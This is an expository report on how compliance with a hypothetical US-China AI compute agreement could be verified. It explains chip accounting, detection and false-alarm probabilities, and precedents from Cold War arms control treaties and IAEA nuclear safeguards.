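# Detection Probability and Deterrence in the Verification of AI Compute Agreements

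## What the verifier has to detect, and how detection is measured

Verifying an AI compute agreement means checking whether a state is keeping its promise to limit its AI development, mainly by counting, inspecting and monitoring the chips on which AI runs. The verifier is the state or international body that does the checking, and the inspected state is the one being checked. In an agreement between two rivals, each state has both roles.

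The argument for verification comes from arms control. A state that holds back while its rival presses on in secret may end up at a serious disadvantage, so neither will hold back without some assurance about the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to AI and concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. An inspection scheme may catch a large violation almost every time but a small one almost never. It may also detect a violation too late to matter, or wrongly flag a compliant state. Researchers use statistical models of verification to try to estimate how likely each of these outcomes is.

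### The agreement the models assume

No treaty limits AI training today, so anyone who models verification has to assume one, usually a deal between the United States and China that caps or pauses frontier training (the training of the most capable general-purpose systems). Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that their report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, can be read as an answer to how those two governments would check each other. In a later proposal from the same organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go further. They call for a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of AI training, with verification as a central part because the parties do not trust each other.

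The two governments have announced nothing close to this. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development, and that in September China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow frontier models.

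The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November added little that a verifier could check. Donald Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and that he would not allow strong regulation (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent then described an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, and that the two leaders will next meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A training limit backed by inspections therefore remains hypothetical, as do the detection probabilities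 that people calculate for it.

### Why the checks fall on chips

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model does well on its training data. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which is done in parallel on processors called AI chips. Data centres are the buildings that house these chips, often many thousands to a site, and supply their power, cooling and networking. The total arithmetic used to train a model is its training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

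An agreement that restricted algorithms or data would be harder to verify than one that restricted chips, because people can copy algorithms and data in seconds and a copy leaves little to count. Chips are physical objects, few firms can make the advanced ones, and a frontier training run needs them in large numbers. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres for similar reasons. The chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, while a covert data centre may be hard to find. They add that improvements in distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, make the individual building a poor unit to regulate. A group of sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could matter even if no single site did.

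The narrow supply chain helps only to the extent that the verifier can see all of it. American sales records would not cover chips that China makes for itself, and China is trying to make more. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under US licences, while China builds up its own production. He thinks China is probably many years behind. Even so, a verifier would need access to Chinese factories as well as Western firms' records.

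Chips also differ in computing power, so counting them can mislead. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. The conversion normally compares peak arithmetic speed. On that measure, Nvidia's older A100 is worth about 0.3 H100e and its newer B200 a little over 2. The H200 is worth exactly 1 because it does arithmetic as fast as the H100, even though its larger, faster memory makes it better at some work. H100e is a convention for adding up mixed stocks of chips, and it is accurate enough for a treaty ceiling but too rough for finer comparisons.

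A short calculation connects chips to training runs. An H100 performs nearly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Suppose a training run gets 40% of that in practice. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so one H100 contributes

10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^21 FLOP per month.

A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 10,000 chip-months, such as 2,500 H100s running for four months or 10,000 running for one. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as much. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, which is near the lower threshold.

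The conversion will change over time, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. They also chose a ceiling on pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of general data) partly because it is easy to analyse, and they acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover later stages of training or the running of finished models. Any such change alters how many chips a violation must involve to be worth finding.

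### Declared chips and undeclared chips

The inspected state would first declare how many chips it has, of what type, and where they are. The verifier must then check that the state is using these declared chips as it says, and that no large undeclared stock exists elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues draw the line slightly differently, between declared and undeclared *uses*. Verifying declared uses means checking that models and outputs were generated as claimed, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require. Detecting undeclared uses means looking for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips, but also for unreported work at data centres the verifier already knows about. Dividing by chips is more convenient for the statistics, because some methods require the verifier to have a list of chips.

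The verifier knows the total number of declared chips, so it can draw a random sample from the list and visit the site to check whether each sampled chip is there. It can also audit how the chips were used, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, the verifier checks it, and the operator tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a site has 20,000 H100e and its operator can account for 90% of their chip-hours. The unexplained 10% equals 2,000 chips running all the time, or 24,000 chip-months in a year, enough for about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The same audit result would be tolerable under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP but not under one of 10^25, because the unexplained compute would be more than twice the ceiling.

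The verifier has no list of undeclared chips to sample from. It can compare production and sales records with the declaration to find missing chips, or it can look for direct signs of them. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of evidence for verification as a whole: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but the technical ones need substantial research first, and until that is done a determined state could probably evade them. Scher and Thiergart largely agree, but they think inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips at once if governments let them in. Nobody has measured a detection rate for most of these methods, so modellers have to assume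 one.

The verifier has to add up the capacity in question across both tasks. A state with 5,000 H100e of unexplained capacity at declared sites and another 5,000 in an undeclared stock may have 10,000 to train with, but a verifier that judges each amount separately may find both tolerable.

### Four numbers, and what "90% detection" leaves out

Models of verification use four quantities to describe a check. The first is the size of the violation, in H100e or in chip-months. The second is the detection probability, which is the chance that the verifier finds a violation of that size within a stated time, given that the violation exists. The third is the false alarm probability, which is the chance that the check signals a violation when there is none. The fourth is the time to detection, measured from the start of the violation until the verifier finds it.

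People often quote the detection probability alone, and on its own it means very little. Suppose an inspected state declares 1,000 chips and ten of the entries are bad, meaning that the chip is missing or is not what the declaration says. An inspector picks 100 entries at random and recognises every bad one that comes up. Each bad entry has a 90% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all ten stay out is roughly 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.35. The inspector therefore finds at least one with a probability of about 65%. (The exact sampling formulas come later, and they barely change this figure.)

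Now let the inspector come back every month and draw a fresh sample of 100, while the bad entries stay as they are.

| Bad entries among 1,000 | Found within one month | Within two months | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 5 | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| 10 | 65% | 88% | 96% |
| 22 | 90% | 99% | over 99% |

The probability that this routine detects a violation depends on the size of the violation and the period allowed for finding it. The routine has a 90% chance of detecting 22 bad entries within one month, 11 within two months, eight within three, or a single one within 22 months. An official could therefore truthfully say that it detects violations with 90% probability, while a critic could also truthfully say that it misses a single missing chip nine times out of ten. Their claims about the routine would conflict only if they referred to the same size of violation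 and the same period.

Both choices depend on what the violation would make possible. One missing chip has no military significance, so a 10% chance of finding it is acceptable. The size has to be an absolute amount because the same percentage can mean very different amounts of compute. In a stock of 1,000 chips, 1% is ten chips, but if a state declares a million H100e, 1% is 10,000, enough by the arithmetic above for a run of 10^26 FLOP in ten months. The period has to be no longer than the time the violator needs. A 96% chance of detection within three months is of little use if the violator needs only two.

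False alarms can make a flag nearly worthless as evidence of a violation. If an inspector wrongly flags one good entry in a hundred, through a misread serial number or a clerical slip, a sample of 100 from an honest state produces at least one flag 63% of the time. With ten bad entries on the list, the chance of at least one flag, right or wrong, is 87%, compared with 65% if there were no false alarms. A verifier who gave the violation one chance in ten before the inspection should raise that to only about 13% after a flag.

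The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to check every flagged chip again before accusing anyone. This works well for simple errors but takes time. A verifier can nearly always raise its detection probability by reacting to weaker signs, but this leads to more false alarms or to delays from second checks. False alarms are serious between rivals because an unfounded accusation could bring down an agreement that both sides were keeping.

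### Monitoring, verification and deterrence

Monitoring, verification and deterrence can succeed or fail separately, though discussions of verification often conflate them. Monitoring is gathering evidence, such as an inspector's count, a power reading or a satellite image. Verification, in the strict sense, is judging compliance from that evidence. Deterrence occurs when the inspected state would have cheated but decides against it because of the consequences it expects.

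Suppose that monitoring shows 40 chips missing from a declared site. They may have failed and been scrapped without the paperwork, or they may be the detected part of a larger diversion. No instrument can determine which, so the verifier has to decide how much doubt to accept. If a state turns inspectors away, that does not prove it is hiding a training run, but Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a procedural breach. They also distinguish compliance from safety. A verifier may be certain that a model used fewer operations than the limit and still not know whether the limit guards against the danger that led states to agree on it.

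A correct and confident judgement may still come too late, which is why the US standard of "effective verification" requires findings to leave time for a response. The prospect of a timely finding deters only if the inspected state expects a response that would hurt. A 65% chance of exposure may deter a state with much to lose and little to gain, while even 95% may not deter one that expects to be beyond punishment by the time anyone acts. The state will also act on its own estimate of that chance rather than the verifier's, and it may overrate the verifier's intelligence services or know of gaps that the verifier has missed.

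## The "effective verification" standard in US arms control

Since the late 1980s, the United States has judged arms treaties by a definition of effective verification from Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator. If the other side went "beyond the limits of the treaty in any militarily significant way", Nitze wanted the United States to detect it "in time to respond effectively" and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". He gave this definition to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in hearings on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all US and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty was also the first to allow US inspectors onto Soviet soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). The committee repeated Nitze's definition in *Senate Executive Report 111-6* (U.S. Senate, 2010), its report on the New START treaty with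 Russia.

### What the definition requires

The definition combines a size of violation, a chance of detecting it, a deadline and a result.

Verification must detect violations large enough to be militarily significant, and that size depends on the verifier's own forces as well as on what the violator has hidden. In *Senate Executive Report 104-10*, on the START II treaty of 1993, the U.S. Senate committee assumed that about 10% of US warheads in silos would survive a Russian first strike, along with 65% of those on submarines and 30% of those on bombers. With 500, 1,680 and 1,260 warheads respectively, that leaves 50 + 1,092 + 378 = 1,520 for retaliation. If Russia had secretly kept enough extra missiles to destroy every silo, the United States would lose another 50 warheads and still have 1,470. By this arithmetic, a large hidden force aimed at the silos changes little. A new way of finding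 submarines would threaten far more warheads, and could do so without breaking any limit in the treaty.

On the chance of detection, Nitze told the committee only that he wanted to be "sure". He attached no probability to the word.

The deadline for detecting a violation depends on how long the response would take. If a violation would take three years to change the military balance and the United States would need one year to counter it, the United States has to detect the violation within two years.

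Detecting a violation in time denies the violator its gain only if the response works. Under New START, the United States planned to deploy its missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, so it could add warheads if Russia cheated. It had no comparable response to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a 1972 convention. The U.S. Senate committee wrote that the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for attacks in wartime. If a verifier has a 90% chance of detecting a violation in time, and its response then has a 50% chance of working, it denies the violator its gain 45% of the time.

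### From "adequate" to "effective"

Nitze's wording had a forerunner in the debate over SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. The treaty's supporters promised "adequate" verification. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University defined the term for a mock Senate hearing that summer, in a paper published as the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). They called verification adequate if it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation".

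They supported this with a calculation. A new weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and US intelligence had at least a fair chance of noticing each stage except research. They assumed, pessimistically in their view, that it had only a 50% chance at each of the other four. The chance of the Soviet Union getting through all four unnoticed would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. Since a major programme took at least ten years, they expected the warning to come early.

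The figure of 6% is probably too low, because the chances of escaping detection at the four stages may not be independent. A state that can keep production secret may be good at keeping deployment secret too. In the extreme case, where success at one stage guarantees success at the rest, the chance of escaping is 50%. The figure also counts discovery at deployment, which may come too late. If only discovery during development or testing leaves time to respond, the chance of escaping timely detection is 25% even when the stages are independent.

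Milburn and Watman argued that the United States did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt before raising a suspicion with Moscow, and that the Soviet reply would itself be evidence. This lower standard produces more false alarms, which are acceptable as long as an alarm leads only to a question.

*The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes Nitze's "never-ending attacks" on President Carter, whose administration negotiated SALT II. Yet the definition of effective verification Nitze gave in 1988 was hardly stricter than Milburn and Watman's, since it also tolerated small violations. The main difference is that Milburn and Watman asked whether the prospect of discovery would deter the Soviet Union from cheating, while Nitze asked whether the United States could cancel the gain if it did cheat. In 2010 the U.S. Senate committee pointed out that Nitze's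 definition omitted deterrence and observed that the most effective verification is the kind that deters. It added that analysts rarely measure verification that way because they cannot be certain what the other side's leaders are thinking.

Secretary of State James Baker extended the definition in 1992, when he testified in defense of START, the first treaty to cut long-range nuclear forces. David Hafemeister, a physicist then on the Foreign Relations Committee's staff, writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that Baker repeated Nitze's words and added that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security". The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) had already warned of incremental violations that could alter the military balance.

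Finding a pattern is much harder than finding a single violation. Suppose a state commits ten small violations and the verifier has a 20% chance of noticing each one. The verifier has an 89% chance of noticing at least one, but if it needs three to establish a pattern, its chance of success falls to 32%. Baker's addition therefore requires monitoring good enough to detect small violations that Nitze's definition allows a verifier to miss.

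### Stricter and looser standards

Perfect verification would detect every violation and never lead to a false accusation. The Senate committee conceded in 2010 that no arms control treaty provides it.

A slightly less ambitious aim is to detect violations of any size and accept some errors. Senator Richard Lugar described nuclear treaties in these terms at a hearing on conventional forces in Europe, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991). He said nuclear weapons were so destructive that the United States had to monitor them "down to the last missile and warhead". For tanks and artillery, he said, detecting militarily significant cheating would be enough, and he called this a new and different standard. But Nitze had already applied that standard to nuclear missiles three years earlier, and Baker was about to do so again. Senators and officials were evidently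 using the same terms for standards of different strictness.

Pursuing every possible violation also produces false accusations. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, correcting for the difference in rock between the Nevada and Semipalatinsk test sites. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on testing in 1987, recalls that six agencies split three against three on whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Ronald Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. Direct measurements at Semipalatinsk in 1988 showed that the correction had been much too small, and George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. The instruments had worked, but the faulty correction had affected the estimate for every test.

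Other people value verification mainly for the confidence it builds. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2010 that without New START the United States would have to guess at Russia's forces and might build too many weapons or too few. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association, a group that supports such treaties, agreed that verification can build trust and reduce worst-case planning. But in *New START Verification* (2010), he treated general intelligence about the other side's forces as a side benefit and insisted that negotiators could justify an inspection only if it helped check compliance with a treaty's limits. An inspection regime can build this kind of confidence and still fail Nitze's test if its findings come too late for a response.

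### Confidence levels without percentages

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) is the fullest public account of how confident the United States was in its monitoring. It reports the intelligence agencies' confidence item by item.

| What the agencies had to monitor under START | Their confidence |
|---|---|
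| Number of deployed silo missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers | "Virtual certainty" |
| Number of deployed mobile missiles | Adequate |
| Number of warheads the treaty's counting rules assign to each missile | High |
| Conversion or destruction of missiles, launchers and bombers | High |
| Range and arming of air-launched cruise missiles | Relatively low |
| Number of warheads actually on a deployed missile | Not reliable without inspections |
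| Number of mobile missiles in storage | "Questionable" |

The public report gave no percentage for any of these grades. The grades depend on how visible the object is. Satellites can count silos almost perfectly because silos are large and fixed, but a stored missile could be in any of many buildings. Robert Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for missiles in storage. He judged only that there was no large programme to hide "several hundred or more".

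Whether Gates's assurance satisfied Nitze's definition depended on how many hidden missiles would have been militarily significant. It was too weak if 100 would have mattered, but ample if it took 1,000. The Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to say how many, replying that Russia had little military incentive to cheat. The committee complained that it would have preferred the Chiefs to name significant types and levels of cheating before the agencies worked out which kinds were feasible.

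The government nevertheless called START effectively verifiable, largely because the Soviet Union had just collapsed and officials doubted that its successors had the will or the means for elaborate cheating. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted this, but wrote that the same monitoring gaps would have caused much more concern if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. START thus passed partly because cheating had become less likely, which is separate from the chance of detecting a state that did cheat.

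### Three inspections or seven

Governments were arguing about the right amount of inspection long before Nitze's definition. The first important dispute of the nuclear age, however, began when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how controls should relate to the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, not over how much inspection that would take.

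By early 1963, the number of on-site inspections had become the obstacle to a US-Soviet ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions, but some earthquakes produced similar signals, and the United States wanted to send inspectors to the doubtful sites. It had once asked for about 20 visits a year and had come down to seven. The Soviet Union regarded the inspectors as potential spies and offered two or three. Neither side gave way, and in August they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

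A hypothetical example shows the difference between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose that seismometers record 100 ambiguous events a year, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they recognise a test whenever they visit its site. The table gives their chance of detecting at least one test.

| Secret tests among 100 doubtful events | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
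|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| 5 | 14% | 31% | 68% |
| 20 | 49% | 80% | over 99% |

Seven visits are almost as unlikely as three to expose a single secret test. If there were 20 tests, seven visits would probably expose the programme, while three would have about an even chance. A negotiator therefore cannot say whether seven is enough without deciding how many secret tests would matter. Real inspectors would do better than the table suggests because they would visit the most suspicious sites first. But they might also go to the right place and find nothing, and SIPRI's *Technology and politics* argues that on-site inspection is of more doubtful use than many in the West believed.

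### The SS-20s and the missing SS-23s

The INF Treaty raised the problem of undeclared stocks. Its main target was the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads. Satellites could watch the bases but could not count spare missiles in storage, and some US analysts believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than it declared. Senator Jesse Helms opposed the treaty in 1988, arguing that Moscow had falsified its figures and was keeping a covert force, and he reminded the Senate Foreign Relations Committee of this in 1991.

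Under inspection, the Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s and 509 of their launchers. This proved that at least 654 missiles had existed but could not rule out more. Later evidence tended to support the lower estimates. According to the U.S. Senate committee, US inspectors visiting Soviet and then Russian bases found that some earlier estimates of weapons production had been too high. Because the treaty banned the whole class of missile, a single confirmed sighting would have been a violation. It also banned test flights, without which any hidden missiles would have become less reliable with age.

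The surprise came from a different missile, the SS-23, a shorter-range type that the treaty also covered. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s. Hafemeister puts the number at 72, spread over East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. The United States learned of them only from a public statement, more than a year and a half after the treaty entered into force. Those 72 missiles equal 30% of the SS-23s that the Soviet Union declared and destroyed, but only 4% of the 1,846 missiles of all types that it destroyed under the treaty. Monitoring had failed to find them, but whether it had failed Nitze's standard depends on whether 72 such missiles were militarily significant, and the percentages can support either answer.

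Helms took the affair as proof of deceit, and the US government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. Hafemeister thinks the case was less clear. He writes that US negotiators had not asked about missiles shared with allies, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing missiles, which were under a similar arrangement.

The US government also listed six clear violations of the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times when it should have carried them separately, had left two missiles at a base after they should have been removed, and had refused for ten days to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving the factory at Votkinsk. Hafemeister attributes most of these violations to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and judges none of them militarily significant. He contrasts them with the Soviet destruction of missiles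 able to carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times the number the United States removed.

In contrast, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued in *The Verification Issue* that the wider Soviet record showed treaties had failed to deter violations, and that the violations were often militarily significant. One of its main examples was a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Hafemeister agrees that the radar was a clear violation but says it would not have helped significantly in shooting down US missiles. Both sides knew where the radar was and which article it broke, so better detection would not have narrowed their disagreement about its value to the Soviet Union.

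### New START: lower limits and fewer inspections

New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit on each side's deployed warheads from 6,000 under START to 1,550. It also reduced monitoring. American observers were no longer stationed at the gates of the Votkinsk factory, the two sides exchanged much less data from missile tests, and each could carry out only 18 inspections a year.

James Baker told the Foreign Relations Committee that the new regime did not look as rigorous as the one he had negotiated, and that verification was "even more crucial" with fewer warheads (Baker 2010, *Opening Statement*). John Bolton, a former under secretary of state, made the same argument in a passage quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, listing the inspections, test data and factory monitoring that the United States had lost. The arithmetic partly supports them, since a hundred undeclared warheads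 are 1.7% of a force of 6,000 but 6.5% of a force of 1,550.

Defenders of New START replied that START had needed elaborate verification because its limits were complex. START had separate ceilings for heavy missiles, mobile missiles and the total weight that missiles could lift, and each required its own checks. New START dropped most of these ceilings, so Thielmann considered it effectively verifiable with fewer inspections. He also pointed to better satellites and two new tools: a serial number on every missile and bomber, and the right to see how many warheads a missile actually carried.

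Inspectors could check the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. The Senate committee reasoned that confidence would grow with the number of clean inspections and the scale of the feared cheating, but it did not calculate how fast. If Russia had 500 missiles and had put extra warheads on 25 of them, ten random checks a year would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the 25 in the first year and a 79% chance over three years. If Russia had overloaded 100 missiles, the first-year chance would be about 89%.

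The committee noted that a single overloaded missile might be the result of a clerical mistake if missiles of the same type officially carried different numbers of warheads. Only several such findings would point to systematic cheating, and even then the cheating might be hard to prove.

The committee accepted these odds mainly because extra warheads would gain Russia very little. Gates, by then Secretary of Defense, wrote that he and the military chiefs did not think Russia could cheat in a militarily significant way, given both the monitoring and the strength of US forces. American submarines at sea would survive however many warheads Russia had, and the United States could quickly load more of its own. Gates also restated Nitze's standard that the United States had to detect and answer a significant violation "well before such an attempt threatened U.S. national security".

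The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The treaty has since expired, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* examines its loss. The dispute over verification continues. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research institute critical of past arms control, has published a collection with a chapter titled "Trust Without Verification: The Wrong Approach to Arms Control".

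Critics of New START had a good case that the United States would be able to monitor less of Russia's arsenal than before. Defenders reasonably argued that this was acceptable, but their argument depended as much on the survivability of US missile submarines as on the inspections. If the US deterrent had been more vulnerable, the same ten inspections a year might not have been enough.

### What an AI agreement would have to specify

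Applying Nitze's standard to an AI agreement would require estimates of a violation size, in H100e or chip-months, and a response time. At present, both estimates would be poor. The committee that reviewed START II could estimate how many warheads would survive an attack, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a covert training run of 10^26 FLOP, because its effect on the balance of power depends on what the resulting model can do and how quickly a government can put it to use.

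A state's response time depends on what it has kept in reserve. The United States could tolerate doubt about Russian warheads because it had warheads of its own ready to load. For a state that has paused its AI training, the nearest equivalent would be the chips, staff and plans it needs to resume. If a covert run takes ten months and that state needs four to catch up, its verifiers have six months to find the run and convince their government. If the state has dismantled its data centres and needs a year, even certain, immediate detection would come too late.

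Two rivals may also disagree about how many hidden chips are significant. Under the nuclear treaties, as UNIDIR (2019) explains, no independent body ruled on compliance, and Washington and Moscow each judged the other's conduct. If the United States and China did the same, the side that felt more vulnerable would choose the smaller number.

The Intelligence Committee's complaint of 1992 suggests that governments should decide what size of violation matters before calculating what their monitors can detect. Otherwise they will be tempted to define a significant violation as whatever their monitors can find. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, did put numbers on both the amount and the time.

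## Numerical detection goals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons accepts its inspections, known as safeguards, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The agency plans these inspections around an amount of material, a time limit and a probability of detection.

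### How the three goals fit together

A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material a state might need to make one nuclear explosive. In its current safeguards glossary, from 2022, the IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% of that isotope). For the low-enriched uranium that fuels most power reactors, the figure is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the fuel further and would lose some in the process. At 4% enrichment, that is nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

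The time limit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made all the other parts of the weapon. The table lists these conversion times alongside the timeliness goals, which the IAEA gave in its 2001 glossary and still uses to decide how often inspectors visit.

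| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Fresh compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* describes the goals as a test of whether the agency can detect a diversion within the minimum time needed to make a bomb. The goals don't meet that standard for plutonium metal, because a state that removed the metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb components nearly three weeks before the next one.

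The IAEA plans inspections to have a high, medium or low probability of detection, meaning 90%, 50% or 20%. It generally sets the false alarm probability at around 1%, though in 2001 it said the usual limit was 5%. If every state was honest and the agency ran one statistical test a year at each of 900 facilities, it would have about nine false alarms a year to investigate at 1%, and 45 at 5%.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each containing 1 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, a state must empty at least eight cans. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors must check 251 cans for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, 83 for a 50% chance and 28 for a 20% chance. Monthly visits would require about 3,000 checks a year at the 90% level and 336 at the 20% level. Twelve visits at the 20% level would still give a 93% chance of finding an empty can within a year, but the discovery would probably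 come long after the state had made its weapon components.

These percentages assume that inspectors recognise every empty can they check. If their instruments identify only 80% of the empty cans checked, the 251 checks give an 83% chance of detection. The IAEA warns that the detection probability it achieves may be lower than planned.

The IAEA's monthly visits are meant to catch the sudden removal of a significant quantity, and a full inventory, usually once a year, to catch theft of a little at a time.

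Physics and chemistry roughly determine how much material a bomb needs and how long conversion takes, but they don't determine the 90% detection goal. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more, but calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", so it cannot show that 90% deters and 80% does not. The standard safeguards agreement also requires it to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effectiveness. At a plant with a large plutonium stock, the yearly cap is 30 person-days times the square root of the stock in kilograms. For example, the cap is 600 person-days for 400 kg and 1,200 for four times as much.

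Designers of new schemes face the same trade-off. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) proposes using radiation beams to look for nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. It calculates that 20 to 70 inspection spacecraft could check every satellite over five years, with a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead. Checking a random tenth of the satellites would take only 2 to 20 spacecraft, but the chance of detecting at least one warhead would be 37% even if there were five.

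### Are the goals strict enough?

Critics have long argued that the IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium is too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and later designs needed less. In August 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, publicised its case that the threshold was too high. The next day, a *Wall Street Journal* headline reported that the IAEA itself agreed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats NRDC's proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. The IAEA has kept them, and the teaching slides for Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) still call them "overly generous".

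The present figure is easier to defend for a state's first bomb, since a beginner would probably waste material and choose a cautious design. The other defence is that a lower threshold would make inspections more expensive. If it were 1 kg, one empty can in the store would matter, and inspectors would have to check 900 of the 1,000 cans for a 90% chance of finding it. The critics are probably right about how much material a skilled bomb-maker needs, but lowering the threshold without hiring more inspectors would only make the agency's existing shortfall more visible.

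The IAEA's resources are already stretched. According to Nuclear Policy 101, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from 20 tonnes in 1984 to 420 tonnes in 2019, while the verification budget rose from about $70 million to $160 million.

There is also disagreement about what the goals commit the IAEA to. An advisory group proposed the figures in 1977, and NPEC notes that the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thought they should be criteria for judging whether safeguards work. NPEC's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits his argument. It was awkward for the agency because measurement errors at large plutonium plants can exceed a significant quantity.

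The percentages describe only the accounting. Cameras and seals may also expose a diversion, so the IAEA's overall chance of detecting one may be higher. But the agency has no comparable way to quantify what cameras and seals contribute, so nobody outside it can check whether it achieves 90%. The old goals also no longer apply everywhere, because the agency now tailors its inspections to each state.

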